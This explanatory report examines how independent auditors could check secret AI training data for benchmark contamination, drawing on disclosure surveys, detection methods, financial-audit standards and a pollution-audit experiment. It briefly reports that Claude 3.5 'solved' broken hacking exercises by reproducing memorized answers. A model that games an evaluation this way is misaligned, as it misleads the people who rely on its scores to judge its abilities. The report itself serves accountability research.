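# Independent audits of private AI training data for benchmark contamination

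## Why outsiders cannot check what a model was trained on

AI developers publish their language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, to compare them with rivals' models. (Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) A high score is informative only if the model has to work the answers out. If the questions and answers were in its training data, it may be repeating them from memory. Searching the data would provide strong evidence of whether this happened, but most developers keep the data secret. In a proposed independent audit for benchmark contamination, a trusted outsider would search the data in confidence and publish only a finding.

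The case of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, shows how a dispute can remain unresolved when outsiders cannot check the training data. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* translates an anonymous post from the day after the release, whose writer accused the company of cheating and claimed to be resigning over it. According to the post, the model lagged well behind the best open competitors, and company leadership suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last part of training to get a result that "looks okay". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the claims "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. VentureBeat reported that he also pointed to bugs from a hurried rollout.

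Later reports reflected badly on Meta, but they concerned which versions of Llama 4 it had tested, not the training data. LMArena, a website that ranks models through head-to-head votes, had listed a version that Meta had tuned to please human judges. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the site's complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit"; according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that Meta had admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores. The original accusation, that test questions went into the training data, is no closer to being settled than it was in April 2025. Anyone can download Llama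 4's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, but nobody can extract a list of training texts from them.

### Overlap and contamination

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of general text and code. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets, such as example answers written by people or tasks that the model attempts for a reward. The Llama 4 post was about fine-tuning. Test questions can get into the corpus (body of data) used at any stage.

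In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) define "train-test overlap" as the extent to which a benchmark's test data appears in the training data. They attribute the problem to a change in who chooses the data. Test designers used to fix the training and test sets together. Now the developer chooses the training data and often withholds it, while someone else writes the test and often posts it online, where the developer's web crawler may collect it. Some tests also reuse text that was already public, such as Wikipedia passages. A developer may also store the questions that outside testers send to its model and train the next model on them.

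Overlap between a benchmark and training data is not always cheating, or even a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a benchmark of online comments shared phrases with one large public corpus because both quoted the same news articles. They also found questions from a mathematics benchmark in that corpus, which is a much worse sign. "Contamination" refers only to overlap that can make a score misleading.

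Decontamination means searching the training data for test material, then removing either that material from the data or the affected questions from the test. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, describes the second approach. The developers searched for copied word sequences and passages with similar meaning, built cleaned versions of the benchmarks, and scored the models on both the original and cleaned versions. On most benchmarks, the two scores differed by no more than 2.5 points. The procedure is sensible and the result is reassuring, but readers without access to the corpus cannot check what the search found or missed.

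### Why developers keep the data secret

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scorecard of what such companies disclose, and found them especially opaque about training data. Eight of the 13 met none of the index's five items on the properties of that data, which cover its size, languages and subject areas, whether an outsider has access to it, and whether anyone could reassemble it.

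Copyright is the reason Wan and colleagues name most directly. Several developers face lawsuits over the works they trained on, and Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Publishing a corpus would give future claimants evidence. Some corpora also contain personal data, since developers train on what people type into their products, which adds privacy and legal risks. Developers also license text from news publishers and online platforms. Outsiders know little about these contracts, which can forbid disclosure, and the index generally gives credit to a company that explains that a contract prevents it from answering.

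People tend to think first of competition as the motive for keeping training data secret. Wan and colleagues cite it as a motive for secrecy about computing power rather than data, but it presumably applies to both. Finding a good mixture of data takes expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the mixture from a full description.

IBM's example suggests that these reasons are less binding than they sound and that secrecy is partly a choice. IBM earned all 34 of the index's points for openness about the resources behind its model, including the point for naming a financially independent party with direct access to the data. IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose, so its example does not prove that OpenAI or Google could be as open without greater harm to their business. Developers also have little to gain from measuring benchmark overlap in particular, and few adopted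 the common protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed for it.

### How much developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues made the first careful count of which developers report overlap between their training data and benchmarks. They examined the flagship models of 30 developers, considering only models with results published before September 2024. A developer passed if it had released its training data or published overlap figures with a clear account of the method. Of the nine that passed, four had released their data and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method, and the remaining 20 had published no analysis. Three of the nine had failed at first, but passed after the researchers wrote to them and offered them a chance to add information.

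This standard was deliberately easy to meet, since the survey did not grade the quality of anyone's method, and GPT-4 met it. Yet Zhang and colleagues also describe how OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and claimed no contamination. They write that an outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones he tried. So a developer can publish an overlap analysis and still leave people with good reason to doubt a particular score.

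Later counts found less disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adequately disclosed overlap. The newest count, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), covers 41 releases up to August 2026 whose weights anyone can download, and found that none met the standard for pretraining data.

The counts of nine and zero are not directly comparable because the later surveys apply a stricter rule, under which the developer must report overlap for every capability benchmark on which it publishes a score. Llama 3.1 passed in the first survey and failed in the last because Meta had reported overlap for its key benchmarks but not for others. Islam and Zaman point out that their zeros do not contradict the earlier result. Of the 41 releases they surveyed, 14 come with substantial access to training data, so an outsider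 could measure at least some of the overlap without asking anyone. The secrecy problem concerns the other 27, which include nearly all of the models that most people use.

### What a model's outputs can reveal

An outsider who cannot see the training data can still test the model for contamination, and Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to do it. A tester can give the model a benchmark's name and the first half of a question, and see whether it completes the question word for word. If the developer exposes the model's token probabilities, the tester can check whether unusual words in a test question get higher probabilities than expected for unseen text, or whether the questions get a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one.

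Such evidence is occasionally strong. The research group Transluce found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 "solved" broken hacking exercises by producing memorized answers, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. But a tester who finds nothing cannot rule out contamination. A developer can fine-tune its model not to recite training text, and even an honest developer's model may have learned from a question that it cannot repeat.

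Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of the leading statistical methods for detecting contamination. They ran them on 25 models, including the Pythia and OLMo 2 families and several medical and Polish-language models, and compared each verdict with what was known about the training data. Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct. Random guessing would get about half right, so a verdict from these methods is weak evidence for or against contamination.

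| Method | Correct verdicts | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | needs comparison questions that the model never saw and that are otherwise alike |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | needs far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | cannot separate seen from unseen parts of one dataset |

LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signs that a model has seen a text across a whole set of questions, then tests whether these signs are stronger for the suspect set than for a set the model cannot have seen. It did well on subsets of the Pile, a public corpus, where seen and unseen texts came from the same source. It did worse on benchmarks, which often have a training part that developers are allowed to use and a test part that they should not. The method wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training parts of two benchmarks,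 MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the two parts differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detected this difference rather than actual training. The method also missed real training on a medical exam benchmark for every medical model they tried.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid the need for unseen questions by having a small model write imitations of the suspect text. The small model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, and its imitations were poor. A simple classifier could tell them from the originals without using the audited model, and this difference hid any sign that the audited model had memorized the originals. When Zarzecki and colleagues reran the test with imitations from a generator trained on nearly the full data, correct verdicts on the Pile rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32, but no benchmark contains that much text.

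The third method, CoDeC, assumes that showing a model an example from the same dataset helps it with unfamiliar material, but helps less, or even hurts, when the model has already learned that material. On the Pile, it flagged every part of every subset, so it was right only about the half that the model had seen. Some of its failures elsewhere were verdicts of "uncertain" rather than wrong answers. Zarzecki and colleagues think it is still useful for comparing models and finding unusual ones.

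Zarzecki and colleagues also tried two of the methods on commercial model families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. They could not check the results, because the companies have not fully disclosed their training data. Gemma 3 showed fewer signs of contamination than the others on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and the researchers infer that Google probably did not train it on that benchmark's training set. The error rates above make this inference uncertain.

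Better statistics would help only up to a point, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of a benchmark's questions that the model saw in training, and $m$ the number of questions that the tester tries. Let $e$ be the strength of the signal: the difference between the average familiarity score of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real leak, the smallest leak within reach is roughly

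$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

For a benchmark of 1,000 questions and a signal of $e = 0.5$, the formula gives about 16%, so the test would miss a leak of 100 questions about half the time. Catching a 10% leak reliably would take about 2,500 questions. If exposure leaves no trace in the outputs, no number of questions is enough. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when it called for only a few questions, so these figures are a rough guide. Estimating $e$ also requires questions the model is known to have seen and a matching set it is known not to have seen, and an outsider lacks these when the corpus is secret.

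Even a real gap in performance may have a cause other than training data. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. An agent may do better on a famous benchmark because the tasks were in its training data, but it may also look up a solution during the test, or the surrounding software may leak one. The study compared performance on the benchmark with performance on matched tasks from outside it. This comparison could not identify training as the cause, and the gaps it found were inconclusive.

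Secret tests and newly written tests can avoid the need to check training data, and both are worth having. But the public has to trust whoever holds a secret test, and a new test becomes outdated once developers train on newer data. Neither helps assess the scores developers have already published on public benchmarks.

### The proposal

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that transparent records of what went into a model remain the most reliable basis for claims about benchmarks. If developers will not publish their training data, the next best option is to let one trusted person or organization inspect it. The auditor would sign a nondisclosure agreement, search the data for the test questions, keep everything else confidential, and publish a finding that others could rely on. Most reasons for keeping a corpus secret apply less to a confidential inspection than to publication, although some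 supplier contracts may forbid even an inspection. Zhang and colleagues stress that measuring overlap is hard even with the full training data, though much harder without it.

In this report, an audit checks a claim that somebody has made against criteria fixed in advance. An evaluation, by contrast, measures what a model does, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Much of the literature uses "audit" more loosely, for almost any outside test of a model. If a developer states that no question from a given benchmark was in its training data, an auditor can determine whether that is true without running the model, and the model's performance doesn't affect the result. As of December 2026, no regime exists for auditing private training data in this way.

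## Stating the claim the auditor will check

An auditor cannot check the statement "our model is not contaminated" because it doesn't specify which model, which of its training data, or which tests the developer means. The word "contaminated" also has no agreed meaning. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the definition as a matter of active research. Two honest people could search the same corpus and reach opposite verdicts. Before the search begins, the developer has to write down exactly what it claims, and the auditor has to know what would make the claim false.

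### Assertion, criteria and materiality

Financial auditors face the same difficulty with a company's statement that its accounts are fair. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditing listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, a company that presents its accounts as fair also makes narrower assertions, explicitly or implicitly. For example, it asserts that the goods it lists as assets existed on a given date and that the accounts include every debt they should.

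For training data, the assertion is the developer's exact written claim, such as "no question from version 2 of this test is in the data we used to train this model". Checking this claim is more like checking a company's list of debts than checking its goods. An auditor can count the goods in a warehouse, but to show that no debts are missing from the list, the auditor has to look for debts the company has not mentioned. Similarly, the auditor of a corpus has to look for test questions that the developer says are absent.

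Criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for judging whether the assertion is true. Accountants take theirs from a financial reporting framework, a set of published rules that determine, for example, whether goods shipped on December 31 count as this year's sales. Training data has no such framework, and each developer picks its own rules, so the assertion has to include them.

Materiality is the size an error must reach to matter to those who rely on the claim. PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. The auditor must turn this into a specific amount of money, and sets lower amounts for sensitive items, such as deals between a company and its insiders. People who rely on benchmark scores are mostly comparing models, so the natural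 unit of materiality is percentage points. Suppose a model leads its rival by three points on a test of 500 questions. If each leaked question helps the model only on that question, five leaks can explain at most one point of the lead, while fifteen could explain all of it.

The PCAOB also has auditors plan their work using a threshold for total error that is below the material amount, to allow for errors they miss. A corpus search needs the same margin. If ten leaked questions would be material and the search finds about four in five of the leaked questions, an auditor who finds eight should suspect that the corpus contains ten.

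### What the assertion has to specify

A single product name can cover several models. For the exams in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a version from March 1, 2023, the written questions on an unfinished version from February 23, and a biology olympiad on one from the previous December. Its contamination analysis of academic benchmarks used the base model, before fine-tuning on human feedback. OpenAI disclosed these differences and found that the feedback stage barely changed the average exam score. Still, a claim about "GPT-4" would have covered at least four models with different training histories. The choice of version can matter a great deal, as it did in the dispute over Llama 4, where Meta used different versions for different benchmarks.

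The assertion also has to say which stages of training it covers. OpenAI compared the exam questions with GPT-4's pretraining data only. It thought the human-feedback data was too small to be likely to contain any particular question, but "did not check explicitly". *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers concentrated instead on midtraining, a late stage that uses more selective data, and on the stage that extends the length of text the model can handle, because earlier studies suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Both choices are defensible, but a reader told only that the developer "decontaminated the training data" would assume that it had checked every stage.

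Some training data reaches a model indirectly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of the post-training data. But Nemotron 3.5 Super started from the weights of an older model, Nemotron 3 Super, and was then trained to imitate a larger one over a trillion tokens. Test questions in either of those models' training data could still influence the new one. An assertion limited to the data that NVIDIA fed directly to the new model would leave this out. Zhang and colleagues add that developers may not have good records of what went into each stage, which would make the assertion hard to write.

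Benchmarks also have versions and parts, and a claim can be true of one part but false of another. OpenAI deliberately included some of the training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in GPT-4's training data. Developers are allowed to do this, and OpenAI checked separately for GSM8K's test questions. The claim "GPT-4 did not train on GSM8K" would therefore be false, while "GPT-4 did not train on GSM8K's test questions" could be true. The Olmo 3 team searched for every part of each benchmark because it had scored its models on the training parts of some benchmarks to get larger samples. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another open model family, whose developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. If they later published a score on any other benchmark, their decontamination would not support that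 score.

The developer must also decide whether questions, answers or both count as contamination. OpenAI searched for the questions and ignored the answers. A question without its answer is usually less serious, since the model has not seen the solution, and researchers treat the two cases separately. For example, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained one small model on a corpus with the test texts added, and another on a corpus with the texts followed by the correct answers. For reading tests, the developer must decide whether the passage counts too, since it may be an old news article that many websites have copied.

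Finally, the claim needs a cut-off date. Developers update models without renaming them, and a claim that was true of the data in June may be false by September. The date also establishes which tests were already public when training ended. A test published after that date can still be contaminated. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a test with hidden answers that came out after the company had built its training set. The training set still contained some of the web pages that the test's creators had used.

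### How the match rule changes the answer

The hardest item to settle is what counts as a match. Most rules look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. The rules below come from four of the developers that passed the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which quotes or summarizes all four rules. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Natural Questions is a set of factual questions.

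| Model | What the developer looked for | When it counted as a match | Test questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols | any of the three appears in the pretraining data | 25% of HumanEval, about 0.6% of MMLU |
| Llama 3.1 | shared 8-grams | the share of the question's tokens inside them reaches a limit set for each test | 52% of Natural Questions |
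| Qwen2 (strict rule) | shared 13-grams | any one appears in the pretraining or post-training data | 75% of HumanEval, 11.2% of MMLU |
| Apple Intelligence | shared runs of 4 to 13 tokens | any one appears, unless it is a common phrase | none: Apple used the rule to remove training documents |

The gap between GPT-4 and Qwen2 is not due to the rules alone, because the two companies trained on different data. A cleaner comparison comes from Qwen2 itself, since Alibaba applied two rules to one corpus. While building the corpus, it removed a training text $s_t$ if some test text $s_e$ satisfied both

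$$|\mathrm{LCS}(s_t,s_e)| \ge 13 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathrm{LCS}(s_t,s_e)| \ge 0.6\,\min(|s_t|,|s_e|).$$

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, a 100-token question and a longer web page might share a run of 20 consecutive tokens and have an LCS of 40 tokens. This rule would keep the page in the training data because 40 is less than 60, but the strict rule in the table would flag the question because of the 20-token run.

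The finished corpus should contain no matches under the first rule, but under the strict rule it contained three quarters of HumanEval and 31.7% of MATH. Alibaba attributes most of these matches to code snippets and equations so common that seeing them gives no real help. That is plausible. In 2020, GPT-3's developers used a deliberately cautious rule that flagged more than half of the material in a quarter of their benchmarks, and removing the flagged material hardly changed most scores. But a developer that could choose its rule after seeing both results could truthfully report HumanEval as either clean or 75% contaminated.

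For Llama 3.1, Meta followed a proposal in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) and set the limit for each test at the level where overlap appeared to help the model most. This is a sensible way to study the effect of overlap, but in an audit it means that nobody knows what counts as a match until someone has scored the model, and that the flagged shares can't be compared across tests. The method can also fail. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 52% overlap with Natural Questions had virtually no effect on the score, and for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the rule flagged so much that Meta could not make a useful estimate.

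GPT-4's rule is easy to state, but it depends on chance because an auditor who drew three different strings from each question could get a different list of contaminated questions. Apple exempts any phrase that appears at least 1,000 times. This deals with boilerplate, but taken literally it would also exempt a test question that people had copied a thousand times, which is the kind a model is most likely to have memorized.

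A contamination rule can have more than two outcomes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large corpora, measures the share of a test entry's 50-character strings that appear in the corpus. It calls the entry clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The unit of counting also needs a definition. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which covers Chinese and English text, counts each Chinese character as half a token, so its "13-gram" can be up to 26 Chinese characters long.

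### What recent model reports say

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe decontamination in more detail than older ones, at least for models whose developers are fairly open, but some still claim more than their method can support. *FLUX* (2026) reports screening about 62 million documents for exact and near-exact copies of nine benchmarks and removing 243, and says this ensured "contamination-free inputs". The screening ensured only that the filter found no more copies of those nine benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* is more careful and states plainly that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

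An assertion should count test questions instead of training documents, because someone relying on a benchmark score needs to know what share of the questions appeared in the training data. The two percentages can differ widely. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples from the Nemotron post-training data, about 0.09% of the total, but those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of all the questions NVIDIA searched for. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon*, 0.026%, is a share of documents. It comes from a fine-tuning dataset of reasoning examples, one of two datasets from which the developers had not finished removing matches when they compiled their removal figures.

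A description of decontamination may apply to different data than the reader has in mind. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a public corpus of text translated into 36 languages and describes how its developers removed benchmark material from the English originals for a controlled experiment. They state clearly that the corpus they released is not decontaminated, so a company that trained on it and cited their procedure as evidence of decontamination would be making a false claim.

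### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim a developer can make is that it ran a stated filter on stated data, which can be true even if the filter missed nearly all the contamination. An auditor can confirm this claim by checking the code, settings and logs, and by rerunning the filter on part of the data. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a family of medical models, describes suitable logs that list every sample removed from each dataset and the test question it matched.

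A more useful claim is that no copies above a set threshold remain in the data. To check it, the auditor has to search the final training data directly, ideally all of it. Spot checks are of little use when copies are rare. At the rate of 0.026%, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 77% chance of containing no copies. PCAOB lists cases for examining every item, including when software can apply the procedure to all of them, as it can with a search for copied text. The auditor also needs evidence that the data includes everything the model trained on.

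The claim that no paraphrases or translations remain is much harder to support. A program can measure similarity of meaning, but a person or another model has to decide which similar texts reveal a benchmark question. NVIDIA tested its own system on more than 10,000 disguised versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with harmless texts on the same subjects. The AI judge caught 87.5% of the disguised questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one harmless text. That is a good result, but a search that misses this many known cases cannot establish that none remain. A developer could reasonably claim instead that a search with a measured success rate of, for example, 80% found no paraphrases.

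Readers most want the auditor to confirm the claim that contamination did not raise the reported score. A search of the training data can establish this alone only if it shows that too few questions leaked to matter. Otherwise the auditor needs evidence about the model's performance. The usual method compares scores on the full test and on its unflagged questions, but the results are hard to interpret. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, OpenAI flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 scored 76% on the whole test but 84% on the unflagged part. Leaked questions presumably did not make the model worse, so the flagged questions were probably harder. This claim can also be true when the stricter-sounding ones are false, since a model may gain nothing from the copies it saw.

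The second claim, that no copies above a threshold remain, is the best starting point for an audit. It concerns only the data, software can check it fully, and a low enough limit on the number of copies also limits how much those copies could have raised the benchmark score.

### A model assertion

Suppose that Alder Labs, an invented company, announces that its model Heron 2 scored 81% on FieldMath, an invented test of 500 mathematics problems with published solutions, and that the nearest rival scored 78%. Alder sets the limit at five questions, worth at most one point, so that its lead would survive if every leak had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It allows no leaked solutions, just as financial auditors set lower limits for sensitive items. Its match rule requires half of a question to appear in a single document, which excludes most stock phrases without exempting a question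 that people have copied widely. The assertion could then read:

> Alder Labs states that no more than five of the 500 FieldMath questions, and none of the 500 solutions, are present in the training data of Heron 2. "Heron 2" means the weights that Alder Labs released on September 14, 2026 and used to obtain its published FieldMath score of 81%, not later updates under the same name. "Training data" means every document that Alder Labs used to train those weights, from the start of pretraining until training ended on August 31, 2026, including all fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and text generated by other models. Heron 2 did not start from the weights of an earlier model. "FieldMath" means the 500 test questions in version 1.2, published on March 2, 2026, and their 500 published solutions, but not the practice questions. To compare texts, the auditor ignores capital letters,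 spacing and ordinary punctuation, and treats each word, number or mathematical symbol as one unit. A question or solution is "present" if a single training document contains runs of 13 or more consecutive units from it that together cover at least half of its units. A question or solution shorter than 13 units is present only if a training document contains all of it. This statement covers copied text only. Alder Labs makes no claim here about paraphrases or translations, or about whether any text in the training data affected the score.

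## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

Alder Labs now needs an auditor to check its statement about Heron 2. If it hires one in the usual way, it can pick a firm it expects to be lenient, pay its fee, decide what it may examine, read the report before anyone else does, and hire a different firm next year if it dislikes the result. This control can affect the finding even if nobody lies. The written assertion defines what counts as a match, but the auditor still has to decide how hard to look for datasets that Alder Labs has not mentioned and how far to trust an incomplete log. An auditor who hopes to work for Alder Labs again has a reason to decide these questions in the company's favor.

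### How a developer can influence its auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can ask several firms how they would treat a month of missing training records, then hire the one with the most forgiving answer. The fee and the prospect of another contract put pressure on whichever firm it hires. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

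If the company being audited controls the scope, even an honest audit can be useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. Alder Labs could similarly limit an audit by letting the auditor search the pretraining data but not the reinforcement learning tasks. If it has the right to approve the report, it can also cut an awkward finding or delay it until Heron 3 has made it irrelevant.

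An auditor that refuses a developer's money can still have other ties to the developer. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has said that it takes no funding from the leading labs, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes criticism of its closeness to them. One of the lead investigators in a METR inquiry at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the inquiry ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. AI companies reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. That is probably true, so a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

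### When the auditor owns the benchmark or works for a rival

The benchmark's owner is well placed to audit for contamination but may have conflicts of interest. It knows every version of the questions and where copies have circulated, and if the questions are secret, nobody else has to see them. However, an owner that sells access to its benchmark loses business if the questions turn out to have leaked, and one about to launch a replacement may gain. The owner may also depend on the developer it would be auditing.

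FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is an example. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's funding of it became public only that December, when the company announced a record score for its model o3.

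Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them, since the agreement allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

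When Epoch AI published these terms in January 2025, it was still finalizing a hold-out set of 50 problems kept back for independent testing. OpenAI would own these problems too, and would receive the questions but not the solutions. This would prevent OpenAI from training a model on the official solutions, but not from training on the questions with solutions worked out by its own staff or models.

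OpenAI staff said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it. That may well be true, and an auditor could check by searching the training data. Epoch AI knows the problems best, but OpenAI paid for them and had already commissioned harder ones, so a finding of no contamination from Epoch AI would persuade few doubters. Any other auditor would need a copy of the problems, and under the agreement Epoch AI could not share them without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could therefore have blocked that auditor's search by withholding consent, even if it allowed access to its training data.

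Rivals are also awkward candidates. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a plan for two rivals to test each other's models, and Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs do the same. A rival has the skills and a strong motive to look hard for faults. This might work for testing a finished model, but an audit of training data would show the rival the data mixture that the developer spent so much to find, and a damaging verdict from a competitor would be easy to dismiss. Two companies that audit each other might also be lenient, since each knows that the other will audit it in turn. An accounting or consulting firm with a competitor among its clients has a weaker form of the same conflict.

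### An experiment with pollution auditors

Much of the evidence that payment affects auditors is only suggestive. For example, one study compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Fees may have influenced that agency's ratings, but other differences between the agencies might explain the pattern.

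*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites that comparison and reports a field experiment that gives much better evidence. The researchers worked for two years with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed to commission a yearly audit, in which an outside firm visited three times and measured emissions. The plant chose and paid the auditor, but the rules otherwise looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports.

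Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers put a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, then made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter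 earned 35,000.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first row covers all pollutants and shows that false reports fell by about 80%. The other two rows cover airborne particles, and "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The gap between the last two rows under the new rules shows that some false reporting continued.

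Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants reduced their water pollution. This result is less certain than the one about the auditors. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, and the average fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if one caps the most extreme 1% of readings, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

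The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency whatever the re-checks find. If nobody re-checks, an auditor can collect the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a side payment. The accuracy bonus does seem to have helped by itself. When the bonus began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

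### How far the result carries over

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and the 80% figure certainly isn't a forecast for AI. In Gujarat, a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200, and some auditors made up numbers. A respected AI evaluator is unlikely to invent search results, and more likely to accept a weak explanation for a missing dataset. Nobody has measured how often that happens or how much random assignment would reduce it.

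Re-checking should work better on a corpus than on a factory. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. A stored corpus stays the same, so two teams that apply the same match rule to it should get the same count. But re-checking only 20% of audits would be too little, because each firm would do so few. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, if the re-checkers picked 20% of readings independently. A firm that audited one AI developer a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check each time. Somebody would therefore have to re-check part of every audit.

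The biggest difference is that a court had made Gujarat's audits mandatory, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one. The regulator did use its powers. About 10% of the plants that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline the audit. The experiment therefore supports a particular design for a compulsory system, but provides much less evidence about whether that design would survive in a voluntary one.

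### What accounting changed after Enron

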